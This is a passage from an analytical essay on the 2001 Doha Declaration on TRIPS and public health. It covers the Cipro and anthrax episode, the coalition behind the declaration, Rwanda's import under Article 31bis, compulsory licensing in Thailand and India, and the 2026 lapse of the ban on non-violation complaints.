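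The United States did not follow Canada at first. On 18 October a spokesman for the health department said there was no need to lift the patent, since other drugs worked and Bayer could meet demand. Five days later, according to BioCentury's *Bayer to sell U.S. discounted Cipro* (2001), the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, told members of Congress that he would try to strip Bayer of the patent unless it offered a substantial discount. Bayer gave way, and on 24 October the department, HHS (2001), announced that it would buy 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.77, with options on another 100 million at 85 cents and 100 million more at 75 cents. Its press release did not mention the threat. Canada demanded the same price and got it.

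The American government never overrode the patent, and if it had, it could have cited the emergency provision in TRIPS. But Brazil had been bargaining over HIV drugs in much the same way. In 2001 it threatened to license a copy of Viracept, and the Swiss company Roche cut the drug's price there by 40 per cent. Earlier that year the United States had brought a WTO complaint against a Brazilian law that allowed local manufacture of patented drugs.

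The table compares the two emergencies.

| | Anthrax in the United States | HIV in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease or infection | 22 | About 25 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 400,000 in South Africa alone, from 1997 to early 2001 |
| Price of patented drugs | $1.77 a tablet, cut to $0.95 | About $15,000 a year before the price cuts |
| Treatment available | Enough antibiotics for 12 million people, planned for January 2002 | About 10,000 people on combination therapy |

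People made the comparison at the time, and it was easy to understand, though a little unfair because American officials were preparing for a much larger attack that never came. KFF Health News' *Bayer Agrees to Sell Cipro to Federal Government*, a digest of the day's press, put the story under the heading "Patent Hypocrisy?" and noted that Washington had urged African countries not to override patents on HIV drugs. Arti Rai, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Thompson's action had made AIDS activists and developing countries more cynical. If anthrax was a crisis, she said, then "a lot of things can be called a crisis". Her remarks appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate*, just before trade ministers met in Doha in November.

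### The industry's defence

Drug companies argued that patents pay for research. According to Soave, developing a new drug takes about 14 years and more than a billion dollars on average, and a company would struggle to recover that money if copies went on sale from the first day.

The need to fund research is a good argument for drug patents in the United States and Europe, but a much weaker one for patents in Africa, where the companies earned so little. Forman cites 2005 figures showing that Africa and the Indian subcontinent together made up 2.3 per cent of global sales of patented drugs, while North America, Europe and Japan made up over 85 per cent of the pharmaceutical market. Even if the companies had lost every African sale, their research budgets would hardly have changed.

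The companies had more reason to worry about precedent. If governments override patents whenever they declare a crisis, companies may avoid working on the diseases most likely to cause one. An analyst at Lehman Brothers warned that Thompson's threat over Cipro could deter companies from helping the government prepare for bioterrorism. But a spokesman for PhRMA, the industry's trade association, said that Thompson's remarks reflected unusual circumstances and set no precedent.

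Another defence was that patents were not keeping HIV drugs from Africans. A study published in a medical journal on 17 October, the day before Canada announced its order, seemed to support this. In *Do patents for antiretroviral drugs constrain access to AIDS treatment in Africa?*, Attaran and Gillespie-White (2001) checked the patent status of 15 antiretrovirals in 53 African countries. Half of the drugs had patents in three countries or fewer, and the most common number of countries was zero. Countries that had granted any of these patents had typically granted them for four of the 15 drugs.

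Most African countries offered drug patents, so companies had evidently not bothered to apply for them in most places. Attaran and Gillespie-White also found that treatment was scarce whether or not a country had patents. They blamed poverty, the cost of treatment, regulation, import taxes and, above all, a lack of foreign aid. PhRMA's own survey found patents in about 21 per cent of cases, and PhRMA called Africa "a patent desert", according to Treatment Action Group's *Nongovernmental Organization Access Effort Dealt Stealth Blow By Ivy League Development Institute*.

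Aid groups replied that the patents were in the places that mattered most. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Comment on the Attaran/Gillespie-White and PhRMA surveys of patents on Antiretroviral drugs*, the two surveys found patents in between 150 and 172 of the 795 possible combinations of 15 drugs and 53 countries, or about a fifth. But this count gives a rarely used drug in a tiny country the same weight as a standard treatment in South Africa, where 4.7 million people had HIV.

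MSF pointed out that the most popular combination, AZT with 3TC, was patented in 37 of the 53 countries, and nevirapine, another drug suited to poor countries, in 25. Many of the unpatented drugs were impractical as a first treatment because doctors had to monitor their side effects or patients had to follow awkward diets. Patients also need several drugs at once, so a patent on one can block a cheap combined pill even if anyone may copy the others. MSF estimated that half of all Africans with HIV lived in countries with significant patent barriers.

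The finding that patents and access were unrelated is also less informative than it sounds, because access was dismal almost everywhere in Africa, which left very little variation for patents or anything else to explain. Attaran and Gillespie-White list the high cost of treatment among the real obstacles to access, but patents were one reason it was high.

Critics also drew attention to the money behind the study. Treatment Action Group noted that Gillespie-White's institute received $25,000 from the drug company Merck after the manuscript was complete. This matters less than it otherwise would, because the aid groups used the study's counts to argue the opposite.

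Attaran and Gillespie-White were right that many African countries could have bought generic HIV drugs without breaking any patents, and that these countries lacked the money to buy them. MSF agreed that the countries needed more aid. But the same aid buys three times as much treatment if the drugs cost a third as much. According to Forman, access to antiretrovirals in sub-Saharan Africa rose from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent over about six years, mainly because of economic changes. Prices fell and large new aid programmes began in the same years, so the rise doesn't show how much of the problem was due to patents.

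### What did most to change opinion

The South African lawsuit probably moved more people than the ciprofloxacin affair or the history of drug patents. There is a lot of evidence for this, though it comes from petitions, press coverage and official statements rather than polls. A petition against the case gathered 250,000 signatures. European governments that Oxfam had accused of going along with American pressure told the companies to stop. Forman describes the case as a tipping point, after which even *Time* and the *Washington Post* began to question whether companies should enforce patents in poor countries. Forman advocates a legal right to medicines and may overrate a case that campaigners won, but she acknowledges that other disputes, such as the American complaint against Brazil, added to the pressure.

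It is harder to say how much of this anger was about selective enforcement. Forty companies suing a government during an AIDS epidemic would have looked terrible even if they had sued every other government too. Many people who signed the petition may have known nothing about compulsory licences in Canada.

The ciprofloxacin affair is better evidence that hypocrisy itself matters, because Thompson's threat to Bayer did not raise drug prices in Africa or do any other new harm to patients there. But people had seen the United States threaten to use a measure it discouraged other countries from using, and the Los Angeles Times reported that this emboldened the developing countries' negotiators. They had put forward their draft declaration in September, before the first anthrax diagnosis, so the affair can only have strengthened an existing demand.

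The late adoption of drug patents in Europe and Japan probably did the least to persuade the public. Oxfam's campaign paper opens with deaths, prices and trade threats, which are much easier to explain than Swiss patent law. This also fits Chow and Levin's experiment, in which reminders of recent American misdeeds lowered approval of the government more than reminders of old ones. The history of patents was more useful to governments such as India's, which had a generic industry to protect and could point out that Switzerland had once done the same.

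## How the coalition behind the Doha Declaration formed

By April 2001 public anger had led the drug companies to drop their case in a South African court, but this did not settle what TRIPS allowed. Only the WTO's member governments could do that. The governments that most wanted an answer had small markets and little bargaining power, yet in November they won a declaration that large companies and their home governments had opposed. Odell and Sell (2006), in *Reframing the issue*, attribute much of this success to the coalition's arguments and unity. The coalition persuaded people in rich countries to treat drug patents as a public health issue, although the industry had long described copying as theft. It also stayed together when the United States offered some of its members a separate deal.

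### Africa asks for a meeting

On 4 April 2001 Zimbabwe, speaking for the African members, asked for a special session of the TRIPS Council, the WTO committee that oversees the TRIPS agreement. According to *Africa Presses WTO on Drug Patents* (Capdevila, 2001), no government had until then mentioned reviewing the patent rules in the preparations for Doha. Tadeous Chifamba, the Zimbabwean diplomat who presented the request, said that public outrage over AIDS drugs was "leading to a crisis of legitimacy for TRIPS".

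American and European officials suggested setting aside a day to discuss patents and drugs at the TRIPS Council's regular June meeting. Raghavan (2001), in *Africa wants Special TRIPS Council meet on patents and drugs*, thought this would have lowered the issue's profile. The African governments insisted on a separate session and got one on 20 June.

By then Brazil, India and others had joined the African countries. Brazil's mission submitted the joint paper, which the WTO's *TRIPS and Public Health* (2001) lists as coming from the African Group and 17 other countries. Most of the African governments wanted to import cheap drugs, whereas Brazil and India wanted to protect their own drug factories. These interests were complementary, because a country with no drug industry gains little from a right to license copies unless another country is allowed to make and export them.

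The Africa Group opened its statement to the session by referring to the funeral of Nkosi Johnson, a South African boy with HIV. It accepted that patents were important and asked members to confirm that governments could protect health without fear of lawsuits or trade pressure. The group made the charge of a double standard politely and in one sentence, saying it looked to "the rich experience of our developed country partners" in using compulsory licences.

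That restraint was probably wise, because in Morse and Pratt's experiment, governments that cited special circumstances did better than governments that attacked the rule. The African governments were citing an emergency under a treaty that already provided for emergencies. Campaigners could be blunter. James Love, who ran the Consumer Project on Technology, a small American advocacy group, told reporters that compulsory licensing was "primarily a northern tradition". He counted 178 such licences that the United States had issued on software patents in September 2001 alone.

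The American delegation replied that TRIPS already struck the right balance. It denied that the agreement authorised parallel imports and advised members to avoid documents from outsiders who lacked "the WTO's expertise". Other rich countries were less firm. *TWN Report on the WTO Discussion on TRIPS and Public Health* (Oh, 2001) records that the European Commission agreed that governments could issue compulsory licences for any reason if they followed the procedure, and that Norway urged rich countries to hold back from disputes until the law was clearer.

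### What the campaigners and Cipla contributed

The campaign groups started work well before the governments did. *Global public action in health and pharmaceutical policies* (Koivusalo and Mackintosh, 2009) traces their cooperation to a seminar that a German organisation held in 1996. In 1999, Love's group, Health Action International and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) met in Amsterdam and agreed a list of detailed trade demands. One was that countries be able to make medicines for export under Article 30 of TRIPS, which permits limited exceptions to patent rights.

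A clause to much the same effect appeared in the developing countries' draft in September 2001. Odell, in *Negotiating Trade*, describes such campaign groups supplying analysis and proposals to delegations behind the scenes, though the similarity does not prove that the campaigners wrote this clause. A small mission in Geneva may have one or two people covering every subject at the WTO, so free legal help on patents would be useful to it.

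MSF and Oxfam also brought publicity. MSF had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999, and its doctors could describe patients they had no drugs to treat. Ellen 't Hoen, who coordinated its medicines campaign, was good at explaining TRIPS to the public. She told reporters that the treaty "regulates Barbie dolls and medicine very much in the same way".

Patients spoke through the Treatment Action Campaign, the South African group that had joined the court case. The group was hard to dismiss as a government mouthpiece because it was also pressing its own government, which was reluctant to admit the scale of the epidemic.

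ACT UP, an American network of AIDS activists, pressured US politicians. Its members disrupted Al Gore's campaign appearances in 1999, and in May 2000 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13155. The order barred the US government from pressing countries in sub-Saharan Africa to change laws that widened access to HIV drugs, provided those laws complied with TRIPS. It did not bind drug companies, whose suit against South Africa continued for another 11 months, and any later president could revoke it. In February 2001, African governments worried that George W. Bush might revoke it, until the new trade representative, Robert Zoellick, reassured them.

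In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian generic manufacturer, offered MSF a year's supply of a three-drug HIV treatment for $350 a patient, about a fortieth of the usual price in rich countries. It offered the treatment to governments for $600. *Public Health Outweighs Patents As Deal Paves Way for Broad Trade Talks* (Winestock and Cooper, 2001) includes a timeline that dates an earlier Cipla offer, at a 90 per cent discount, to September 2000 and shows the big drug companies following a month later. Cipla stood to gain new customers, but it also gave campaigners an actual price to cite, so they no longer had to argue about what the drugs might cost without patents.

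### Rival drafts and a separate offer to Africa

By the autumn, the developing countries seemed to have won already. The companies had withdrawn their lawsuit, and the United States had dropped its WTO complaint against Brazil. In the Doctors Without Borders transcript *Access to Medicines and the Doha WTO* (2001), a reporter asked 't Hoen why anyone still needed a declaration. She answered that public pressure had been enormous but would not always be, and that countries wanted more security than public pressure could give them.

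The coalition put forward its draft on 19 September. Counts of its sponsors range from 46 to 60, partly because more countries signed on later. The first of the draft's 14 points was that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health". Other points would have allowed production for export and extended some deadlines by five years. Another would have barred governments from using threats or rewards to stop poorer countries from protecting health, according to the text in Raghavan's *Developing country proposals for Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS* (2001).

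The United States and Switzerland opposed it. Pruzin (2001) reported that Stuart Harbinson, the Hong Kong official who chaired the preparations, postponed talks on 24 October because the two sides were so far apart. Harbinson's draft of 27 October, preserved in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha* (2001), included two versions of the main paragraph.

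| | Version the coalition supported | Version closer to the American position |
|---|---|---|
| What it affirmed | A right to protect public health | An ability to use the exceptions already in TRIPS |
| Which health problems | Any | Crises such as HIV/AIDS and other pandemics |
| Effect on TRIPS | Nothing in it shall prevent health measures | No change to anyone's rights or obligations |

The difference in scope mattered because cancer and diabetes are not pandemics. The coalition had gained a hearing because of AIDS, but the epidemic also gave the United States a reason to limit any concession to AIDS and similar diseases.

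Harbinson's draft also included the terms of an offer that American officials had already made to part of the coalition. The least developed countries would not have to protect drug patents until 2016, and other countries in sub-Saharan Africa would get five years without WTO complaints over measures to widen access to drugs for HIV and other pandemics. Brazil and India would get neither concession. Cooper and Winestock (2001) reported in *Zoellick Has Taken Pains To Woo African Leaders And Get a Deal* that American negotiators hoped to "peel away" the African countries. Zoellick had been courting them for months, with a greeting in Swahili and a million dollars for a WTO fund.

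The offer was clever because the Africa Group had itself asked in June for longer deadlines and a freeze on disputes, though for developing countries in general. American and Swiss diplomats had also been telling African governments that Brazil and India would gain most from a declaration, which may have been true, since both countries manufactured medicines.

But the offer was weaker than it seemed. Oh (2001), in *Update on Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health*, pointed out that the TRIPS Council already had to grant the least developed countries extensions if they asked, and that these were not limited to medicines. The freeze applied only to measures improving access to "patented" drugs, which might leave out generics, and did nothing about pressure outside the WTO. Oh was not a neutral source, as a legal adviser to the Third World Network, a campaign group, but delegates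 could check these points against the treaty.

The countries the offer was meant to attract did not accept it as a substitute for the strong wording. On 11 November, two days into the conference, campaigners including Doctors Without Borders (2001) issued a statement welcoming a declaration by 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries in favour of that wording. The least developed countries still got their extension to 2016.

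### The final bargaining

The stalemate lasted for the first three days in Doha. Kahn (2001), in the New York Times, credits Zoellick with arranging the compromise, working closely with Kenya and Nigeria despite strong opposition from the drug companies. India and Brazil appeared satisfied with it. The ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect health, with "should" being softer than "shall", and left the problem of exports for later.

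Reporters disagreed about which diseases the deal covered. Kahn understood it as limited to AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and other diseases likely to spread widely. A day later Winestock and Cooper wrote that it would also help with cancer, diabetes and asthma. Harvey Bale, the drug industry's chief lobbyist, complained that the text was too ambiguous for a company to know what it meant. The ambiguity probably made the declaration easier to sign, since each side could interpret it in its own way.

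### Other explanations for the result

Winestock and Cooper reported the explanation of Youssef Boutros-Ghali, Egypt's trade minister, that rich countries had realised they would leave Doha with nothing unless they conceded on medicines. The WTO's previous conference, in Seattle in 1999, had collapsed amid street protests and a revolt by poorer members. The United States and Europe badly wanted to launch a new round of trade talks at Doha, but that required the consent of all 142 members. An American official told Kahn that settling the drug dispute would also take away a "moral trump card" that India was using to rally opposition to other proposals.

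Fear of another failure like Seattle gave the coalition its leverage, but a threat to block the round was credible only if many countries made it together. A vote would have served them less well. Morin and Gold (2010), in *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment*, note that three-quarters of the members could legally have adopted an interpretation of TRIPS. That meant 107 votes, and the highest count of the coalition is a little over 80, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health "the fight is not over"*.

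The fear of failure also does not explain why the United States gave way on medicines in particular, since Zoellick refused India's equally strong demand for faster cuts in textile quotas. One person involved in the talks told Kahn that the Americans had chosen concessions that would not cause "concentrated pain". Textile makers had few but very committed supporters in Congress. Drug companies also had powerful allies, but they had so few African sales to lose that the concession would hurt them much less.

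African sales had been just as small in 1998, when the companies sued South Africa, and in June 2001, when American officials were still defending a narrow reading of the treaty. Small sales meant a concession would cost little, but they don't explain why it came in November.

Shame may be part of the answer. Morin and Gold observe that a government can boast that a trade deal helps its own industry, but not that it has raised the price of medicine in poor countries. This supports Odell and Sell's emphasis on public health, though Morin and Gold's 54 interviews mainly concern the follow-up negotiations that ended in 2003. The comparison with textiles doesn't settle whether shame played a part either, because drug patents were more embarrassing to defend than textile quotas and conceding on them meant giving up less.

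The coalition's demands were also fairly modest. Shadlen (2004), in *Patents and pills, power and procedure*, argues that developing countries lacked the power to rewrite TRIPS, so they tried to clarify it and affirm rights they already had. The United States could therefore sign and tell its companies that nothing had changed. Koivusalo and Mackintosh think the campaign as a whole had more influence over what governments discussed than over the solutions they chose.

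### Conditions the coalition depended on

One success cannot show which of its circumstances were essential. The consensus rule and the prospect of a new round have the best claim, because without them the United States could have ignored the coalition. A similar coalition in another field should have better prospects the more of these conditions it meets:

1. The enforcer wants something that it cannot get without the complaining countries' agreement. Access to a few small markets would not be enough.
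2. Outsiders can see the harm and connect it to the rule. A slow loss of income or technical skill is much harder to photograph than an untreated patient.
3. Somebody can supply a working alternative at a known price, and would do so if the rule allowed it.
4. The coalition's members need one another. If the producers among them can prosper without the buyers, or the buyers can get what they need from the enforcer, a separate deal becomes tempting.
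5. The members have expert advice from someone other than the enforcer, so that they can tell what a separate deal is worth.
6. Campaigners in the enforcer's own country can make its politicians pay for holding firm.
7. The existing rule already contains exceptions that the coalition can ask to use. A coalition that has to demand a new right, or the repeal of a rule, faces a harder task.
8. Giving way costs the enforcer's industry little compared with the other concessions under discussion. This can change quickly if buyers in rich countries start asking for the same terms.

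## What the Doha Declaration changed and how it was used

Trade ministers adopted the Doha Declaration on 14 November 2001. It did not amend TRIPS, and most of its seven paragraphs confirmed rights that governments already had on paper, so its value depended on whether they could now use those rights without punishment. They could at the WTO, where no rich country brought a case against a health exception in the next twenty years (Syam, Munoz and colleagues, 2021, *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health*). But the declaration did nothing about pressure outside the WTO.

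### What ministers agreed

In paragraph 4 of the declaration, ministers agreed that TRIPS "can and should be interpreted and implemented in a manner supportive of" each member's right to protect public health, and especially to promote access to medicines for all. If a clause on patents has two plausible meanings, this paragraph favours the one that makes medicines easier to get. Lawyers argued for years about whether WTO panels had to take the declaration into account. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes, a panel decided that it was a "subsequent agreement" among the members, which general treaty law treats as a guide to the original treaty's meaning.

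Paragraph 5 lists some of the flexibilities. Each country may grant compulsory licences and choose the grounds for them. Each country may also decide what counts as a national emergency, and ministers named HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and other epidemics as possible examples. A government facing an emergency need not ask the patent owner for a voluntary licence first. According to Syam and colleagues, a country that disputed the emergency before a panel would have to prove its case. A government may also grant a compulsory licence when there is no emergency, for example for a cancer drug.

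The same paragraph leaves each country free to allow parallel imports, which settled a point the American delegation had disputed in June.

Paragraph 6 concerns countries that cannot make their own drugs. Drugs made under a compulsory licence had to be sold mostly in the country that issued it, so these countries could import little of what was made under licence elsewhere. Ministers could not agree on a remedy, so they told the TRIPS Council to find an "expeditious solution" by the end of 2002.

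Paragraph 7 of the Declaration excused the least developed countries from granting or enforcing drug patents until 2016. WTO members have since extended the exemption to 2033. A country loses it when it becomes too prosperous to count as least developed. The least developed countries asked to keep such exemptions for twelve years after leaving the category, but rich countries had not agreed by 2021.

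The final declaration left out two clauses from the coalition's September draft. One was the ban on threats and rewards. The other would have banned "non-violation" complaints against health measures, in which a government sues at the WTO even though nobody has broken a rule.

### The export licence and its one completed use

The TRIPS Council's solution came eight months late, on 30 August 2003. African governments and their allies had wanted a simple solution, such as using Article 30, as campaigners had demanded in 1999. A WHO representative also favoured using Article 30. The United States wanted a temporary waiver with many conditions, limited to grave epidemics such as AIDS. The compromise had no list of diseases but kept many of the conditions. It became a permanent part of TRIPS, as Article 31bis, in 2017.

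Rwanda is the only country that has received drugs this way. Canada passed an export law in 2004, and MSF led about three years of preparation for an order of pills combining three HIV drugs. The manufacturer was Apotex, the company that had won and then lost Canada's ciprofloxacin order in 2001. The process worked as follows:

1. The drug had to be on a list attached to the Canadian law and to meet Canadian marketing standards, although no Canadian would take it. It won approval in June 2006.
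2. Apotex had to try to get a voluntary licence from every company with a patent on the combination.
3. In July 2007 Rwanda notified the WTO of the drug it wanted and the expected quantity. As one of the least developed countries, it did not have to show that it lacked factories.
4. Canada's patent commissioner granted Apotex a compulsory licence on 19 September 2007, according to *Canada's implementation of the Paragraph 6 Decision*. Apotex could make only the quantity Rwanda had notified, and had to send all of it there.
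5. Apotex had to make the product look different from the original, so that nobody could divert it to a richer market unnoticed, and to publish the quantity and markings on a website before shipping. The patent owners were entitled to a royalty based on the drug's economic value to Rwanda.
6. The first batch arrived in September 2008, 27 months after the drug's approval.

Two shipments supplied enough medicine to treat 21,000 patients for a year. Apotex then said it was reluctant to do this again unless Canada simplified the law.

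Canada created some of the trouble itself by restricting eligible drugs to a list and limiting licences to two years, neither of which TRIPS requires. In *The politics behind the implementation of the WTO Paragraph 6 Decision*, Esmail and Kohler (2012) found that intellectual property and compliance with TRIPS dominated the 2004 parliamentary hearings on the law. The departments of industry and trade were in charge, and witnesses hardly discussed the obstacles an importing country might face. Those obstacles came up at a review in 2007, after which the government decided that the case for changing the law had not yet been made.

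Igbokwe and Tosato attribute the mechanism's failure partly to its procedure but more to economics. Each licence covers a fixed quantity of one drug for a named buyer. If more patients need the drug, the exporter has to start the process again, and if fewer do, the importer usually cannot pass the surplus to a neighbouring country. This makes it hard for a factory to produce enough to bring its costs down. The patent owner, meanwhile, can wait until the generic company has done this work and then offer the drug for less, or give it away.

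Many campaigners think poor countries avoid Article 31bis because they fear retaliation. Igbokwe and Tosato reject this because governments fairly often issue ordinary compulsory licences, which take the same rights from the same companies. This is a good argument, but the two kinds of licence involve different governments. Brazil, Thailand and India, which have issued ordinary licences, have drug factories and some bargaining power. A country that needs Article 31bis is likely to be smaller and poorer, and may have more to fear.

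Some countries also did not need the mechanism. Ghana considered using it for HIV drugs in 2005 but then bought them on the open market. India had not patented drug products before 2005, so its companies could export many older HIV drugs without a licence. Newer drugs were harder to get. In 2008 Nepal notified the WTO that it wanted to import the cancer drug erlotinib from the Indian company Natco, but the patent owner sued Natco, which withdrew its application. Bolivia tried to import a Covid-19 vaccine from Canada in 2021.

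Governments are still accepting the amendment. At the annual review in November 2026, the TRIPS Council noted that Vanuatu was about to do so, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

### Counting the licences

Governments used ordinary compulsory licences much more than the export kind. Kyung-Bok Son and Tae-Jin Lee, cited by Igbokwe and Tosato, counted 108 attempts to license 40 medicines in 27 countries between 1995 and 2018. Of these, 53 led to a compulsory licence, 18 to a price cut, 16 to a voluntary licence and 21 to nothing. Ellen 't Hoen, formerly of MSF, and her colleagues counted 176 uses of TRIPS flexibilities for health between 2001 and 2016, according to Syam and colleagues. The TRIPS Flexibilities Database, run by the group Medicines Law & Policy, lists 64 requests for compulsory licences from 2004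 to 2008 alone, 53 of them mostly for AIDS medicines.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 't Hoen and colleagues | 2001–2016 | Uses of any flexibility | 176 |
| Son and Lee | 1995–2018 | Attempts at a compulsory licence | 108 |
| Son and Lee | 1995–2018 | Compulsory licences issued | 53 |
| TRIPS Flexibilities Database | 2004–2008 | Requests for a compulsory licence | 64 |

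These numbers differ mainly because they measure different things. The highest includes flexibilities other than compulsory licences. Son and Lee's 108 attempts include some from before Doha, and half of the attempts ended without a compulsory licence. By contrast, more than 80 per cent of the database's 64 requests from 2004 to 2008 were granted. Governments made 44 of those requests, and a health ministry probably has a better chance of persuading its own government than a generic company or a patients' group does.

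All of these counts probably miss some threats made in private, because a minister who mentions a compulsory licence in conversation and then gets a discount may leave no record.

Even the highest count is small compared with Canada's. Esmail and Kohler note that Canada issued 613 compulsory licences to make or import medicines between 1969 and 1992, more than eleven times what Son and Lee found worldwide over an equally long period. The comparison is rough because Canada licensed drugs routinely. Canada ended the practice in 1993 as part of joining the North American Free Trade Agreement and the WTO.

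Since 2008, generic companies and campaigners have kept requesting licences at roughly the old rate, but governments have shown much less interest. The declaration's wording did not change in that time, which weakens the case that it caused the earlier surge. AIDS drugs became cheap and international aid paid for many of them, which removed the most urgent reason for licensing. Governments may also have found licences for other diseases too politically damaging.

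### Which countries wrote the exceptions into law

To issue a licence, a health minister needs authority from the country's own patent law, not just the Doha Declaration. Many of these laws permit less than TRIPS does. Some restrict licences to health emergencies, and others require the approval of several agencies. A survey by WHO and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, found that only 33 developing countries had laws that took full advantage of the freedom to allow parallel imports.

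Domestic need seems to explain some of the differences. A statistical comparison of patent laws from 2000 to 2012 found that democracies where fewer people with HIV could get treatment were quicker to add public interest as a ground for compulsory licences. Countries that relied more on foreign companies for AIDS drugs were quicker to allow compulsory licences on patents that their owners were not using locally.

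This looks more like self-interest than indignation. Politicians whose voters needed drugs gave themselves the power to obtain them, as someone who doubted that hypocrisy was important would have predicted. But the result is a correlation, and countries with severe epidemics also had more campaigners and foreign advisers. Passing a law is also much easier than using it against a company whose home government objects.

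### Thailand and India test the limits

Thailand tested how much protection the declaration gave. Between 2006 and 2008 its government licensed seven patented medicines for HIV, heart disease and cancer. It did so without first negotiating with the patent owners, which TRIPS allows for public non-commercial use, and set royalties at 0.5 to 2 per cent of sales.

In 2007 the United States placed Thailand on the Priority Watch List and withdrew duty-free treatment from Thai exports. Abbott, the American owner of the HIV drug Kaletra, withdrew a range of new medicines from Thailand, including treatments for arthritis and high blood pressure. The French company Sanofi threatened to sue the Indian company that was exporting a generic to Thailand. On 10 July the European trade commissioner, Peter Mandelson, wrote to the Thai government questioning the legality of its licences, but two days later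 the European Parliament passed a resolution supporting countries that used the flexibilities.

No country brought a WTO case against Thailand, and Abbott later reversed its withdrawal. *The looming spectre of ‘non-violation complaints’*, an article by Gopakumar for the campaign group Third World Network, reports that the licences saved $370 million over five years and paid for the treatment of another 84,158 patients. Those gains were probably worth the loss of a tariff preference, but a smaller country that saw what happened might still have decided against issuing similar licences.

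The response to Thailand also looks selective. Italy's competition authority ordered the licensing of finasteride's active ingredient in the same year, and a German court allowed a compulsory licence for an HIV drug in 2017. Syam and colleagues say that such licences in rich countries attract far less scrutiny. The German case is closer to Thailand's than the Italian one, which is not a close match because TRIPS sets looser conditions when a government is correcting anti-competitive behaviour.

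India relied more on refusing patents in the first place. Section 3(d) of its patent law bars patents on new forms of known drugs unless they work better than the old ones. Without such a rule, a company can patent a slightly different salt or crystal of its own drug and keep competitors out for longer. The Swiss company Novartis argued in the Indian courts that Section 3(d) breached TRIPS, and lost. The US government has repeatedly complained about the section in its annual reports on trade barriers but has not challenged it before a WTO panel.

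In 2012 India also licensed sorafenib, a drug for kidney and liver cancer that Bayer sold as Nexavar. According to Gopakumar, generic drugs for these cancers in India cost up to 97 per cent less than the patented versions. The licence led to trade talks between the United States and India. Neither cancer is an epidemic, so India was relying on the broad reading of the declaration that the coalition had fought for.

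The pressure seems to have eased. Igbokwe and Tosato think hostile reactions to compulsory licences have become rarer and milder, and they mostly credit campaigners who made those reactions embarrassing. In its 2021 Special 301 report, the US Trade Representative did not question other countries' licensing rules, which Syam and colleagues describe as a first.

Companies still challenge licences in court. ViiV Healthcare and Shionogi contested Colombia's licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir before the court of the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc. The judges ruled unanimously for Colombia on 27 April 2026, according to Make Medicines Affordable's *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026).

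### Stricter terms in trade deals

TRIPS sets only minimum standards, so a government can give up freedoms it has under TRIPS by signing another treaty. Under American trade agreements with Jordan, Singapore and Australia, each country may issue compulsory licences only to correct anti-competitive behaviour, for public non-commercial use or in extreme urgency. These limits largely remove the freedom to choose the grounds for licences that ministers confirmed at Doha. Singapore and Australia also agreed not to make patent owners share know-how with a licensee.

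Other clauses restrict generics without mentioning compulsory licences. Under data exclusivity, a regulator cannot rely on the original company's trial results for a set number of years. A generic maker with a valid licence might then have to repeat the trials, which would cost too much and put patients through experiments whose results are already known. American agreements with Chile and Morocco also contain data exclusivity clauses. Under patent linkage, the regulator withholds approval of a generic while a patent is in force.

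The United States signed its agreement with Jordan in October 2000, more than a year before the Doha Declaration, so these deals did not begin as retaliation for it. Australia, a rich country, also accepted such terms. Igbokwe and Tosato do not think trade deals are the main reason Article 31bis failed.

Still, bilateral bargaining suits a large economy much better than the WTO does, because the smaller country usually wants the deal more and has no bloc like the Africa Group to support it. The Trump administration's trade agreement with Argentina requires Buenos Aires to repeal its own version of Section 3(d) "expeditiously", according to Gopakumar. Argentina keeps its rights under the Doha Declaration but has promised not to use one of them.

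### The lapsed ban on non-violation complaints

In March 2026 governments also lost their protection against non-violation complaints under TRIPS. If India lawfully licensed a Swiss company's cancer drug, for example, Switzerland could file such a complaint, conceding that India had broken no rule but arguing that the licence took away a benefit Switzerland had expected when it signed TRIPS. If Switzerland won, India would not have to cancel the licence, but it might have to offer compensation.

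TRIPS barred non-violation complaints for its first five years, and WTO members then kept renewing the ban. It lapsed on 30 March 2026, after members failed to renew it at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon (WTO, *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*, 2026). Members had no major fight over medicines there, and *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (Gervais, 2026) presents the failure mostly as a by-product of a chaotic meeting at which Brazil and Turkey were blocking a separate agreement on digital trade.

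Gopakumar probably overstates the risk in warning that any country issuing a compulsory licence would now invite a legal challenge. The United States and Switzerland, the main supporters of such complaints, have said that nobody could use them against a measure that a TRIPS exception covers. Gervais, a law professor who has followed the question since the treaty's negotiation, thinks the conditions for winning are very hard to meet. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) also doubts that many cases will follow. The South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) goes further, arguing that the complaints remain unavailable even without the ban.

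But a panel would not have to accept the American and Swiss assurances, and no panel has ever ruled on such a complaint under TRIPS. Gervais expects the main effect to be in bilateral trade talks, where the possibility of a case is a new source of leverage. A health ministry with few lawyers may prefer not to test the threat.

Colombia, India and Bangladesh raised the matter at the TRIPS Council in April, and some members called for restoring the ban. The WTO's General Council met for two days in October and reached no concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

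### How much the declaration achieved

One view is that Doha made TRIPS tolerable to governments that had resented it, because they could comply and still buy generics in a crisis. India is the best example, since it began patenting drugs on schedule but kept Section 3(d) and the power to issue compulsory licenses. On this view, the exceptions protected the treaty by giving governments less reason to violate it.

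A sceptic would reply that the declaration changed little. It restated existing rights, and the United States had already dropped its complaint against Brazil before ministers met. The export mechanism supplied only one country. The surge in licences might have happened anyway, because AIDS treatment was expanding quickly and donors were paying for it. Thailand lost trade benefits after it issued compulsory licences, as the declaration allowed.

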